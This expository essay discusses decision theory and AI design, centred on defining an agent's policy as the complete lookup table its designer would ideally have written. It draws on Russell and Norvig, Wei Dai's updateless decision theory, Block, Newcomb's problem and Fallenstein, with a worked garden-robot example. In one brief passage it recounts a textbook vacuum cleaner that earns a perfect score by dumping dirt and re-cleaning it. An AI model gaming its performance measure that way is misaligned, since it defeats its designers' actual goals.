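# Defining an AI's policy as the lookup table its designer would have written

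## What the table is and who is supposed to write it

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a robot, or a person. One way to specify an agent is to imagine a table that lists every sequence of observations it could make and gives an action for each. For any agent of interest, the table would be too large to build, but it can still define the right action in situations the agent's builders never thought about. The right action is the one they would have entered in the table if they had had unlimited time to fill it in.

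The idea draws on AI textbooks and decision theory. The textbooks use tables to separate what an agent does from the code that makes it do so. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well, provides ways to rank tables. In 2009, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum with a good deal of informal work on decision theory for AI, combined the two and made the agent's designer the table's author.

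### The parts of the table

An observation is whatever reaches the agent's sensors at one step, and an action is what the agent does in response. A history is the sequence of observations the agent has received so far. A row pairs one history with the action assigned to it, and a table, or policy, has one row for every possible history. If the agent acts partly at random, each row gives the probabilities of different actions instead of a single action.

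Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, hold that specifying an agent's action for every history says "more or less everything" there is to say about the agent. They distinguish the table of these actions, which is a mathematical description of the agent from outside, from the agent program, which is the finite code that runs on a real machine and produces the actions. The program can be much smaller than the table. Their standard example is a vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares and senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. There are four possible observations, so the table has four rows for the first step, sixteen more for the second, and so on without end. The program needs three lines, because the action depends only on the latest observation.

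It is also possible to write an agent program that does nothing except consult the table. Russell and Norvig call it the table-driven agent. In the vocabulary used here it looks like this:

```
function TABLE-DRIVEN-AGENT(observation)
    kept in memory between calls:
        history, empty at the start
        table, complete from the start
    add observation to the end of history
    action ← the entry for history in table
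    return action
```

The program never reasons about anything. All the intelligence, if there is any, went into filling in the table beforehand.

Counting the rows is easy. Suppose that P different observations are possible at each step and that the agent lives for T steps. There are P histories of length one, P² of length two, and so on, which gives

rows = P + P² + … + P^T = Σ P^t, for t from 1 to T.

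If the agent has A actions and does not randomise, each row can hold any one of A entries, so the number of possible tables is A raised to the number of rows. For agents with cameras or microphones, the number of rows and the number of tables both exceed the capacity of any physical storage almost immediately.

Tables can be ranked by expected utility, which is the average value of a choice's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A prior is a set of probabilities for the ways the world might be, fixed before any observation. Given a prior and a value for each outcome, every table has an expected utility, so we can compare tables to find the one with the highest.

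### A robot with six rows

A garden robot's decision problem is small enough to write out in full. On each of two mornings, the robot senses whether the soil is dry or wet, then either waters or waits. Each morning the soil is dry with probability 1/2, independently of the other morning and of anything the robot has done. Watering dry soil is worth +1, watering wet soil is worth −1, and waiting is worth 0.

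With P = 2 and T = 2 the table has 2 + 4 = 6 rows, and with two actions there are 2⁶ = 64 possible tables. The best of them is this one:

| History | Probability of reaching the row | Best action | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 1/2 | water | 1/2 |
| wet | 1/2 | wait | 0 |
| dry, dry | 1/4 | water | 1/4 |
| dry, wet | 1/4 | wait | 0 |
| wet, dry | 1/4 | water | 1/4 |
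| wet, wet | 1/4 | wait | 0 |

The contributions add up to an expected utility of 1. A robot that always waits gets 0, and so does one that always waters, since its gains on dry soil cancel its losses on wet soil. A robot that waters only wet soil gets −1. Changing any entry in the best table lowers its expected utility, by 1/2 for a first-morning row and by 1/4 for a second-morning row, so exactly one of the 64 tables is best. The agent program for it fits on one line: water if the soil is dry now, otherwise wait.

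In any run, the robot uses only two of its six rows. The other four hold actions it would have taken had the soil been different, and in this garden they affect nothing. So the designer can fill in the table one row at a time, picking the best action for each history without looking at the rest. This shortcut depends on the garden having no predictor, a party that acts on a forecast of what the robot does, including what it would do in rows it never reaches.

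### Describing, choosing and judging with a table

People use tables in three ways that are easy to confuse. One is to describe what an agent does. Any agent that responds to observations has a table, in the sense that a patient enough observer could try every history and write down what the agent does. Even the perverse watering robot has a table, so having one doesn't imply that an agent behaves well.

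Someone can also choose a whole table at once, picking from all 64 complete plans before seeing the soil reading instead of deciding afterward. A reasoner with no limits on its thinking would only ever face that one choice, because it could make every later decision in advance.

Finally, someone can treat one table as the standard and judge an agent by whether its actions match it. Russell and Norvig come close to this when they define a rational agent as one for which every entry in the table is right. They define "right" by a performance measure rather than by what a designer would enter. The designer chooses this measure, which scores the sequence of states the environment goes through. The right entry for a history is the action with the highest expected score, given that history and the agent's initial knowledge.

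The device that concerns us uses the table as a standard and makes the designer its author. An entry is correct because the designer, under ideal conditions, would have written it there. (The designer is the person or group that builds the agent and whose wishes are meant to settle what it does. The table they would ideally have written is the designer's table.)

Russell and Norvig advise designers to score what they want to happen in the environment rather than how they think the agent should behave. In their example, a vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up can get a perfect score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Defining a policy as the table its designer would have written seems to go against this advice. But the example seems to me to support the definition, because the warning applies to hasty designers and the definition assumes an ideal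 one. A designer who filled in every row, with time to trace where each table leads, would notice the dumping and leave it out.

Russell and Norvig give four reasons why nobody could build a serious agent out of a table: no physical memory would hold it, the designer would not have time to write it, no agent could learn all the entries from experience, and even with a table of manageable size the designer would have no guidance about what to enter. The first three don't matter if the table is only a standard for comparison, because nobody has to store, write or learn it. The fourth remains, because a designer with unlimited time to fill in the rows would still have no guidance about what to put in them.

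### The designer as author

The earliest clear statement of the device seems to be in the comments below Wei Dai's forum post of 13 August 2009, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The post proposed what was later named updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses the whole table by its value under the prior, as if it had not yet observed anything, whereas a more conventional agent chooses row by row, picking the best action after each observation given what it has observed. The post describes an algorithm that receives a single string containing all its memories and sensory data, and that picks its output by looking at what would follow in each of the programs that might be the world. It doesn't mention a designer writing a table.

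The table came up when Dai, in the comments, posed a puzzle about two people who each design an AI. The AIs face some problems alone and then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Neither AI can see the other's code. (In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.) If the two people would defect in such a game, they will want their AIs to defect too, and if their favoured decision algorithm would lead the AIs to cooperate, they will have to add an exception. Dai thought exceptions were a bad sign and asked for a better solution.

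Dai attempted an answer by taking the absence of exceptions as an axiom, which led him to the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". Under this rule, when the AI receives an input, it works out what its creator, given enough time and computing power, would have entered for that input in a "giant lookup table" of optimal outputs, and returns that entry. Dai called this Exceptionless Decision Theory and explained in a further comment that the aim was to make it as unlikely as possible that the creator would want to add an exception afterwards.

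In another comment, he describes the ideal agent as the table itself, written by a creator with infinite time and computing power. An actual agent approximates this ideal as well as it can. To make this possible, the creator builds in their own decision theory, prior, utility function (the rule that gives each outcome its value), and memory at the time of coding.

The other participants were not persuaded. One called it "pass the buck" decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then working on a related proposal called timeless decision theory, objected that the instruction was too vague for him to handle because the words "would want" hid all the complexity. Dai answered with a more precise version. Suppose the creator could have installed a giant lookup table in place of the agent. The agent computes which table would have maximised the creator's expected utility at the time of coding,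 under the creator's own decision theory, and looks up its entry in that table.

This is an improvement when the designer is itself an AI with an explicit prior and utility function, because the question is then well defined, even if it is hard to answer. It helps human designers much less, and one commenter objected that an AI's creator runs on a brain, not on a decision theory. Dai suggested approximating the human with a selection of decision theories, priors and utility functions. He added that he was exploring the implications of an idea and did not claim it was good AI design.

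What goes in the table also depends on the designer's decision theory. A commenter described a designer who counts only what their choice causes, and who is building an agent after a predictor has already made its forecast. That designer might well program the agent to refuse a payment that another designer with the same values would have programmed it to make. Dai accepted that the table contains whatever the designer's own decision theory favours. Defining the policy this way therefore leaves the question of which decision theory is correct to the designer, which is presumably the point of the joke about buck-passing.

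The designer is less visible in the way people now define updateless decision theory. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong wiki entry last edited in January 2025, defines the optimal agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, as estimated by its own prior. That definition doesn't include anyone who writes the mapping. But a machine's prior has to come from somewhere, and people commonly picture an updateless agent as continuing to weigh possible worlds by the probabilities its builders gave them when they wrote the code. In that picture, the builders write the table indirectly by choosing those probabilities.

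### The argument in four premises

Together, these ideas make an argument for judging an agent by its designer's table. The version below is a reconstruction. Most of the ideas appear in Dai's comments and some appear in the textbook, but neither source lays them out as premises.

1. A table fully describes an agent, so choosing how an agent should behave amounts to choosing a table.
2. A designer with unlimited time could rank all the tables, so "what the designer would have written" picks out something definite.
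3. The agent should follow the best table even when one of its rows looks bad at the moment the agent arrives there.
4. A limited agent, which can neither store the table nor work it all out, is good to the extent that it approximates the table.

The first two premises are meant to establish that a designer's table exists. The third gives the table authority over the agent's own judgment when it acts, and the fourth extends that authority from an ideal agent to machines that could exist.

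For the garden robot, all four are easy to accept. Six rows cover everything the robot can do that anyone cares about, and its designer can rank the 64 tables with pencil and paper. Each row of the best table holds the best action for the soil the robot has just sensed, so no row looks bad when the robot comes to act on it. The one-line program matches the table exactly, so no approximation is needed. But the example is easy for reasons that do not carry over to other cases. The designer knows the probabilities and the values, nobody in the garden is forecasting the robot's behaviour, and the robot's internal workings use negligible resources and matter to no one.

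## Whether a table captures everything about an agent

If an agent's behaviour is just how it responds to observations, then choosing its behaviour means choosing a table, almost by definition. The first premise also includes the stronger claim that the table fully describes the agent. Two agents can share a table but run quite different programs, so this claim is doubtful if a designer has reason to care which program is running.

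### A conversation stored in advance

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to argue against the view that anything that can reply sensibly to whatever people say to it is intelligent, however it produces the replies. This view is a refined version of the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time and tries to tell which is which.

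Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough to type in an hour, so Block imagines a very large team of programmers listing those that read as conversations in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies convincing, the team might write them in the voice of one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. In a variant, the programmers store a single reply to each possible sequence of messages from the judge. That variant is a table in the sense used here, with the judge's messages as observations and Aunt Bertha's replies as actions.

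The machine would converse well, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He writes, "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers." If it makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his games look brilliant whether or not he is good at chess.

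Block thinks that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even if its designers had put the mechanisms there. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on the processing that produces the behaviour, so two agents with the same table might differ in whether they think. He extends this beyond typed conversation. If an agent's senses can deliver only finitely many distinguishable signals in a finite time, programmers could in principle catalogue those too, and give an unthinking robot every behavioural capacity that people have.

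None of this is an objection to using a table as a standard, because the entries in a designer's table ought to reflect the designer's intelligence. But a designer might also want the agent to understand what it is doing, and if Block is right, no table can specify that.

### Where the entries come from

Block roughly estimated that his machine would store 10^1500 conversations, assuming a hundred sentences per conversation and 10^15 meaningful candidates for each sentence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a more detailed estimate in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He limited the judge to messages of at most 85 words, mostly from a list of the 10,000 most common words, and still counted about 10^367 possible messages per turn. He put the total for fifty exchanges at about 10^17,500, although multiplying his own factors gives 10^18,350.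 By comparison, the observable universe has a volume of about 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any particle.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. The same defence applies to the designer's table, because it is only a standard.

McDermott's other objection concerns how anyone could fill the table in. If an actor plays Aunt Bertha live, the judge is obviously talking to the actor. Now suppose a crowd of actors prepares a reply to every message the judge might send next, and the machine plays back the one that fits. The judge still seems to be talking to the actors, with a short delay. The actors could work two messages ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole hour in advance, and McDermott finds no point at which the judge stops communicating with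 them. He concludes that a table written by people is a recording of their thoughts and shouldn't count as a contestant in the test.

He then describes a way to make the table without any actors. He assumes that a computer program could model Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it would have conscious experiences. The program runs in a loop, reading a message, working out a reply and updating its stored information. Compilers, which turn code into a form a machine can run, sometimes speed up a loop by writing out several rounds of it. Because the conversation lasts at most an hour, a compiler with unlimited resources could write out every round for every possible message, until the program was a vast set of "if" statements pairing histories with replies, which is the lookup table. Each step is mechanical and leaves the behaviour unchanged, and McDermott sees no step at which the program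 would lose whatever mental states it had at the start.

Block had partly anticipated this. In a footnote he says that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, because it does only the most elementary processing. Presumably he would say the same of a table that a compiler had made. Both of McDermott's arguments also move through a long series of small changes, which is risky because removing grains one at a time eventually eliminates a heap of sand, even though no single removal does. McDermott does establish the more modest claim that if a mind can be a program, it isn't obvious that a table derived from that program has no mind.

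The first premise doesn't depend much on whether Block or McDermott is right. Block looks at how the machine processes its input, and McDermott looks at what the table was made from. Neither tries to settle the question by reading the table's entries, which would be the same whoever is right.

### Three robots with one table

Three versions of the garden robot could have the same table but work differently inside. The rule robot runs the one-line program, which waters whenever the soil is dry. The list robot stores all six rows and looks up the current history. The simulating robot runs a detailed simulation of a human gardener, shows her the soil reading, and copies what she does. All three follow the best table and earn an expected utility of 1 from watering.

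They differ in how much memory and electricity they use, how warm they get and how long they take to act. A designer who cares about delay can put it in the table by making the actions more detailed. McDermott has to do this for Aunt Bertha, who would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. A machine that answered both questions at the same speed would be recognizable as a machine, so he stores a time with every character of every reply. A designer could similarly list the heat that leaves the robot's casing as part of each action. This is clumsy, but it works for anything that crosses the boundary between the agent and its surroundings.

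It doesn't work for the simulated gardener. If the simulation is detailed enough, she may have experiences, and the designer may object to creating her every morning and then switching her off. People disagree about whether such a simulation thinks or feels. Block says that a machine that reproduced your behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in your body would not itself be intelligent, though he admits that his case is incomplete. A designer who is unsure still has a reason to prefer the rule robot, and that reason doesn't appear in the six rows.

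The standard answer in expected utility theory is to make the concern part of the outcomes. An outcome can include any feature of the world that someone cares about, including what happens inside a robot. The designer can therefore assign a lower value to outcomes in which a simulated gardener exists. The designer should state this as a wish about the world, such as "no machine simulates a gardener", rather than as a wish about whichever machine is acting. Otherwise two robots built with the same values could conflict because each was concerned with its own conduct.

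This answer preserves expected utility but, I think, not the premise. Suppose the designer counts the simulation as −2 over the two mornings. The rule robot still scores 1, and so does the list robot if we ignore the memory it uses. The simulating robot scores 1 − 2 = −1, while a robot that waits every morning without simulating anyone scores 0. So the best table can yield 1 or −1 depending on the program that runs it, and the designer can't rank it against "always wait" without knowing the program. Once the outcomes include what happens inside the machine, the designer has to rank programs, or at least decide which programs are acceptable before ranking tables.

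The robots also differ in what happens when someone alters them. If an engineer mistakenly changes "dry" to "wet" in the rule robot's program, it waters only wet soil and its score from watering falls from 1 to −1. A single wrong entry in the list robot's memory lowers its score by at most 1/2. But if the season runs to a third morning, the rule robot still acts correctly, while the list robot has no entries for any of the eight new histories. Strictly, the table still settles behaviour, because an altered robot is a new agent with a new table. But designers repair, extend and damage their machines, and the old table doesn't let them predict the new one.

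### Payoffs that depend only on the table

Other parties may also care how an agent works inside. We can call a problem fair if the agent's payoffs depend only on its table. In a fair problem, two agents with the same table have the same prospects, even if their programs differ. The garden problem is fair as long as nobody cares how the robot works inside.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) defines a closely related class of "decision-determined" problems, in which the payoff may depend on what sort of choice the agent makes but on nothing else about the agent. The class includes problems with predictors, such as Newcomb's Problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box and leave another containing a thousand dollars. The payoff depends on the forecast and on what the agent takes, and an accurate forecast depends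 only on the agent's choice. Yudkowsky's class is somewhat narrower than that of fair problems, because he counts only choices that the agent definitely faces at some point. A problem in which a predictor pays an agent for an entry in a row it never reaches could still be fair in the sense used here.

A record of past results can't establish that a problem is fair, because fairness depends on the mechanism that produces the payoffs, including those for choices nobody has made yet. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken vaccine B was ill for a month. People with a certain gene would be ill for only a day after taking vaccine B, but by coincidence none of them has taken it. The outcome therefore seems to depend only on the choice of vaccine, when it also depends on the person's genes.

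In one plainly unfair problem, a predictor penalizes agents for using a particular decision theory, which Yudkowsky calls Q. At seven in the morning, it checks whether the agent uses Q. If so, it leaves the closed box empty; otherwise it puts in $1,000,000, regardless of which boxes the agent will choose. Since nothing the agent does will affect the contents, every sensible agent takes both boxes, including the one that uses Q. That agent gets $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000, though their tables are identical. No change to the table would have helped as long as the agent still used Q. A designer who expects to meet this predictor should build the agent on a different decision theory, but comparing tables will never reveal that.

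Some cases depend on what a row can contain. Robert Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's Problem to philosophers, specified that the predictor leaves the box empty if it forecasts that the agent will decide by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky treats this rule as depending on the agent's algorithm. But if rows can hold probabilities, an agent that tosses a coin has a different row from one that always takes the closed box, so the rule can be fair. It would be unfair if the predictor treated agents with the same probabilities differently because of how they generated them.

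Mild versions of punishing an agent for its decision theory are common. Someone deciding whether to trust a stranger's promise may study the stranger's face, and Yudkowsky points out that how people reason may affect how readily they blush. An observer who times an agent's replies or measures its heat also has information that an ordinary table leaves out. When such observers act on what they detect, the problem is at least slightly unfair.

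### Telling a table from a computation

A finite number of tests can't show whether a closed box is computing a function or looking up the answers, because a table can reproduce any finite set of results. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a forum post, gives a way to distinguish the two if we know the length of the program in the box. A program that computes a function stays the same length however many inputs we try, while a lookup table grows with the number of tests because it has to store data for each input and output.

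To make this precise, suppose we test N different inputs. The table then has M = 2N entries, half of them inputs and half outputs. Let n_i be the number of times that entry i appears, and store it as a code of l_i bits. The table takes up Σ n_i l_i bits in total. If the program is to read the codes without separators between them, their lengths must satisfy Σ 2^(−l_i) ≤ 1, so they can't all be short. Minimising the total under this condition gives l_i = log₂(M/n_i), which assigns the shortest codes to the commonest entries. The result is

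minimum table length = Σ n_i log₂(M/n_i) bits.

The code for searching and decoding the table takes additional space. Any program shorter than the minimum is not a lookup table, at least if a lookup table must store a representation of every input and output.

If the garden robot worked for ten mornings, its table would have 2,046 rows. Each history would appear once, while "water" and "wait" would appear 1,023 times each. The formula gives a minimum of about 28,600 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes, for the table, while the one-line program needs a few hundred bits. If a box passed all 2,046 tests with a program that short, we could be sure it wasn't storing the rows one by one.

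We couldn't be sure an agent was computing the function we had in mind, because it might be computing another that agrees on everything we tested. The argument also doesn't rule out small tables inside larger programs. A program might divide a whole number by ten, take the remainder, and look up the remainder's square in a list of ten. In the post, this counts as computing the function, since the program has a fixed length and works for every whole number. A reader observes in the comments that almost all real programs mix computation with lookup. An argument that rules out lookup at every stage has to rely on the number of different outputs, and the garden robot has only two.

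### What has to be said about the program

A table can specify anything an agent should do after a given history, including when to act and with what probability. But it cannot limit the agent's memory, ban it from simulating people, require that the machine still work after someone edits it, or protect the agent from a party that objects to its decision theory. The designer has to specify something about the program as well to meet these requirements.

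The first premise therefore holds if the designer values only what the agent does to its surroundings and everyone else responds only to what the agent does or would do. If either condition fails, the best table is only part of the specification, and a designer who ranks only tables may choose one that no acceptable program can run.

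## Choosing once between complete plans

The second premise is that a designer with unlimited time could rank every table and pick the best. Game theorists and statisticians studied this kind of choice long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and the statistician who did most to formalise it thought nobody could carry it out in full.

### Looking before leaping

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined a strategy as a complete plan for playing a game. It covers every situation that chance or the other players might bring about, so a deputy or a machine can follow it in the player's place. If all the strategies for a finite game were printed in a book, one to a page, the player would only have to choose a page, however long the game lasted. The garden robot's book would have 64 pages.

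The statistician Leonard Savage applied the same idea to one person facing an uncertain world. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he warned that the subject had scarcely any accepted facts and that he was giving his own opinions. His son Sam Savage recalls in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) that his father summed up his approach as "Look before you leap", in contrast to "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Taken literally, looking before you leap means choosing one policy for the rest of your life after considering everything that might happen. Leonard Savage called this "utterly ridiculous". He thought no one could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

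He therefore confined his theory to what he called small worlds. The economist Ken Binmore, in *Making decisions in large worlds*, defines a small world as one where people can always think through the consequences before acting, and a large world as one where some problems can't be worked out until they arise. Part of chess is now a small world. The economist Peter Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, points out that published databases give perfect play from any legal position with at most seven pieces, though the full game starts with 32.

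Giving the designer unlimited time removes Savage's objection about the size of the task, but Hammond points out that people may be unable to list the possibilities at all. In his example, sailors who know nothing of the Sirens think they are choosing between a direct route home past an island and a detour that gets them home later. Then Circe tells Odysseus that sailors who hear the Sirens sing stay on the island until they die. She adds that he could stop his crew's ears with wax, and that he could listen safely himself if the crew tied him to the mast. Each piece of advice adds branches to his decision tree that no amount of calculation on the earlier tree would have produced. Hammond argues that an agent can know its model is incomplete and still be unable to write down a complete one.

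A table handles events the designer never imagined better than a tree of named events does, because its rows are sequences of sensor readings. If the agent has a microphone, the table already has a row for the Sirens' song, as a pattern of sound. But a designer who has never imagined Sirens has no sensible probability or value for what comes after the song, and will probably fill in that row badly. With unlimited time the designer can fill in every row, but how well depends on what the designer knows.

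It also matters where the designer's probabilities come from. On Binmore's reading of Savage, a person starts with gut feelings, asks what they would believe after each possible course of events, finds that the answers conflict, and adjusts them until they are consistent. Only then can the person work back to a single prior that yields them all. When the economist Maurice Allais showed Savage that his own answers to a set of choices were inconsistent, Savage changed the answers. On this reading, someone who has a proper prior has already considered each row of the table. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, was less impressed by the theory, even as an ideal. He argued that the case for Savage's postulates relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted, whereas Savage's defenders often treat people's violations of the postulates as irrelevant to how people ought to choose.

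### Writing the formula that picks the table

Benja Fallenstein, who worked on decision theory for AI, has made an argument similar to the four premises. It starts with a perfect Bayesian, a reasoner that has a probability for everything it is unsure of, revises those probabilities correctly as evidence arrives, and has unlimited computing power. Such a reasoner could fill in a giant lookup table in advance, so its only choice would be which table to use. Fallenstein compares it to a Carnot engine, the theoretically perfect heat engine, which nobody can build but which people who build real engines can learn from.

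Human designers can't consider every possible table, so Fallenstein gives them an imaginary helper, an AI powerful enough to do so. The designer writes a formula that ranks outcomes, and the helper uses it to identify the best table. Two tables must rank equally if each outcome is as likely under one as under the other. Fallenstein admits that this is a strong assumption, but if the outcomes include everything that matters, it is hard to see what else could favour one table over the other.

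She then uses a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern to determine what else the formula must satisfy. The theorem takes probabilities as given and derives expected utility from a few axioms.

**Ordering.** The formula must be able to compare any two probability distributions over outcomes, and if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. The ranking of A and B also mustn't depend on which other options are available. In one of Fallenstein's cases, a manager, Alice, is about to give Bob the same bonus as last year when a colleague asks her to recommend someone for a project that Bob would love. She can't spare him, so she doesn't recommend him, but she raises his bonus to make up for it. Her ranking of the two bonuses seems to have changed because of an option she turned down.

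Fallenstein lets Alice include anything she cares about in the outcomes, as the garden robot's designer did with the simulated gardener. If Alice cares that the company denied Bob a job he would have loved, the outcomes differ and she doesn't violate the axiom. Fallenstein argues that the axiom still rules out some choices despite this freedom, because people are indifferent to most features of the world and the axiom constrains them wherever they are indifferent. That seems right, but it means the axiom rules out little until the designer has decided what counts as an outcome.

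Other readers objected that people, themselves included, have circular preferences. Fallenstein replied that she wanted a theory to allow the preferences people would adopt on reflection, but that it didn't have to treat every human bias as rational. This works for a designer with unlimited time to reflect, provided that reflection removes the circular preferences. If the designer is a group, another problem is that under standard procedures for cooperation, its ranking of two options can depend on which others are available. Fallenstein suspected that fixing each member's bargaining power in advance would restore a stable ranking, but she offered this as an intuition.

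**Independence.** A possibility that is equally likely and equally good or bad under two tables shouldn't affect which is better. Suppose the designer prefers "water when dry" to "always wait", and then learns of a 3% chance that a storm will wreck the garden before the robot starts. The preference should stay the same. In general, if A is better than B, then for any C and any probability p above zero,

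pA + (1 − p)C is better than pB + (1 − p)C,

where pA + (1 − p)C means getting A with probability p and C otherwise. This axiom is what lets a designer score the robot's table by adding up the contributions of its six rows.

The standard counterexample to independence is a parent with two children and one car to give. The parent may be indifferent about which child gets the car and still prefer to toss a coin, although independence implies that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either. Fallenstein asks whether the parent would be just as happy to let the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher say which of them was better behaved, if either answer seemed equally likely. Presumably the parent would not, so the parent cares about how the decision is made, and "the younger child got the car after a coin toss" is a different outcome from "the younger child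 got the car because I chose her". As with Alice, this reply preserves the axiom by including more detail in the outcomes.

**Continuity** means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A with a small enough risk of C is still better than B for certain. A matching condition covers small chances of something wonderful. So if you prefer $50 to $40, there must be some tiny risk of dying today that you would accept to get $50 instead of $40. Some critics find this absurd. Fallenstein replies that people accept such a risk whenever they drive an extra mile to save $10.

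Still, Fallenstein doesn't think coherence requires continuity. Someone might want to save lives but refuse any probability, however small, of infinitely many people suffering infinite torture. Hammond notes that dropping continuity allows lexicographic preferences, in which a lesser concern matters only for breaking ties on a greater one, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letters only when their first letters match. He doesn't count these preferences as rational in the Bayesian sense. Fallenstein finds that, with finitely many outcomes, a designer with such preferences still has a utility function, but it covers only the greatest concern. The number of lives saved would matter only if two tables gave exactly the same probability of torture. She expects such ties to be extremely rare, and thinks a limited reasoner that seemed to have found one should spend its time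 recalculating the probability of torture.

Ties are more common in some problems than in others. The garden robot's 64 tables have only nine different expected utilities among them, but only because the probabilities are simple fractions. A designer with unlimited time would finish the recalculation, so any tie that remained would be real, and the lesser concern could break it.

If a ranking satisfies all three axioms, there is a function U that gives each outcome a number, and one table ranks above another exactly when it has a higher expected value of U. The ranking determines these numbers except for their zero point and unit, so doubling all the garden robot's payoffs would not change which table ranks highest.

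Of these conditions, the second premise requires only ordering. A designer who rejects continuity can still rank every table, but not with a single number. One who rejects independence can also rank them, but may have to judge each table as a whole instead of adding up its rows. The theorem also doesn't provide a ranking, and one reader who wanted help with decisions about careers and charities complained that it was useful only to someone who already had one.

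### Filling in the rows one at a time

Fallenstein describes two ways for an agent to apply expected utility over time. It can choose an action at each step, taking into account what it will do later, or it can choose a table once and stick to it. She left open which is right. A commenter objected that there is no difference, because the only way to construct the table is to apply decision theory to every possible future history. The commenter argued that applying the theory to events as they happen gives the same actions without requiring more computing power than the universe can hold.

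For many problems the commenter is right. Let x be what the agent observes, y the action it takes, and f(x, y) the value of taking y when the observation is x. Let g be a rule that assigns an action to every observation. Then

E[max_y f(x, y)] = max_g E[f(x, g(x))],

where E is the average over the possible observations, weighted by their probabilities. On the left, the agent sees x and picks the best action. On the right, the designer picks the best rule before anyone has seen x. No rule can do better than the best action for any given x, so the right side can't exceed the left. The rule that assigns the best action to every x does equally well for each of them, so the two sides are equal.

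On one morning in the garden, the best action is worth 1 if the soil is dry and 0 if it is wet, for an average of 1/2. The best of the four rules the designer could choose, "water when dry", also earns an average of 1/2. Over two mornings it earns 1, which equals the robot's expected utility.

A robot without a soil sensor would have to choose between always watering and always waiting, and would get 0. In general, choosing one action for all observations can't beat choosing separately for each. A related result in philosophy, Good's Theorem, is that it is always rational to gather free, reliable information before deciding. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false. They think the correct advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and to gather information first only when that is a way to do so. A table makes the agent's act depend on the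 answer to every question that its sensors can answer.

The identity requires only that the probabilities of x not depend on g. The proof compares the two sides under the same probabilities, so the comparison fails if a predictor changes the soil according to the rule it expects the robot to follow.

The robot's actions may still affect what it observes later. Suppose that watering on the first morning always leaves the soil wet on the second, and that watering dry soil is worth 3 on the second morning instead of 1. A robot that considers only the current morning's payoff will water dry soil on the first morning and average 1.25. A robot that thinks ahead will wait on the first morning, water on the second if the soil is dry, and average 1.5, the same as the best of the 64 tables. The second observation depends on what the robot did on the first morning, but not on its rule for responding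 to the second observation, so the identity holds one step at a time.

Decision theorists usually solve decision trees by starting with the last choices, working out the value of the best option at each, and using those values to settle the choices before them. Hammond treats every choice as the first one in whatever remains of the tree, without reference to earlier plans, so a critic can't point to a gap between plan and behaviour. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Fallenstein call choosing whole tables *policy selection*. They agree that it is often equivalent to settling choices one at a time, but prefer it because of the cases where the two methods differ.

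### Control rules chosen before the machine starts

Engineers sometimes have to choose a complete plan because their machine has too little memory to choose well at each step. Working backwards from the machine's point of view assumes that it remembers all its past readings and actions. A cheap controller may act on its current reading alone and so lose the information it had earlier. In *Designer’s Approach*, a set of notes on stochastic control, the control theorist Aditya Mahajan takes the point of view of a designer who knows how the system works and how likely each disturbance is, but will never see the controller's readings. He traces the general idea to Hans Witsenhausen, who called it the standard form.

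At each step t, the designer picks a rule π, which assigns an action to every reading the controller might get. The designer makes no observations, so their only history is the list of rules they have picked so far. That list determines b, the probabilities of each combination of the system's state and the controller's reading. Let V_t(b) be the lowest expected cost from step t onward. It is zero after the last step, and for earlier steps the designer works backwards:

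V_t(b) = min over π of [ expected cost of π at step t + V_{t+1}(b′) ],

where b′ is what the probabilities will be at the next step if the designer picks π. The designer then starts from the known probabilities at step one and reads off the best rules in order.

Forgetting past readings makes the table much smaller. Over ten mornings, the garden robot's 2,046 rows allow 2^2046 possible tables. If the robot knew only which morning it was and whether the soil was dry, its table would have 20 rows, and there would be about a million possible tables. In the garden, the robot loses nothing by forgetting, because past soil readings don't help predict the current one.

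In other problems, the memory and a good plan both matter. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes an agent moving along an endless row of cells. In each cell, one of two actions earns +1 and moves the agent forward, and the other earns −1 and sends it back to the start. The correct action varies from cell to cell, but the agent gets only two different observations, so cells that need different actions can look the same. An agent that always responds to the same observation in the same way can at best repeat the rewards +1, +1, −1 forever. But the designer can work out the correct action for every step in advance and give the agent a schedule that earns +1 every time. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the schedule earns 10 in total and the best fixed response earns about 4.

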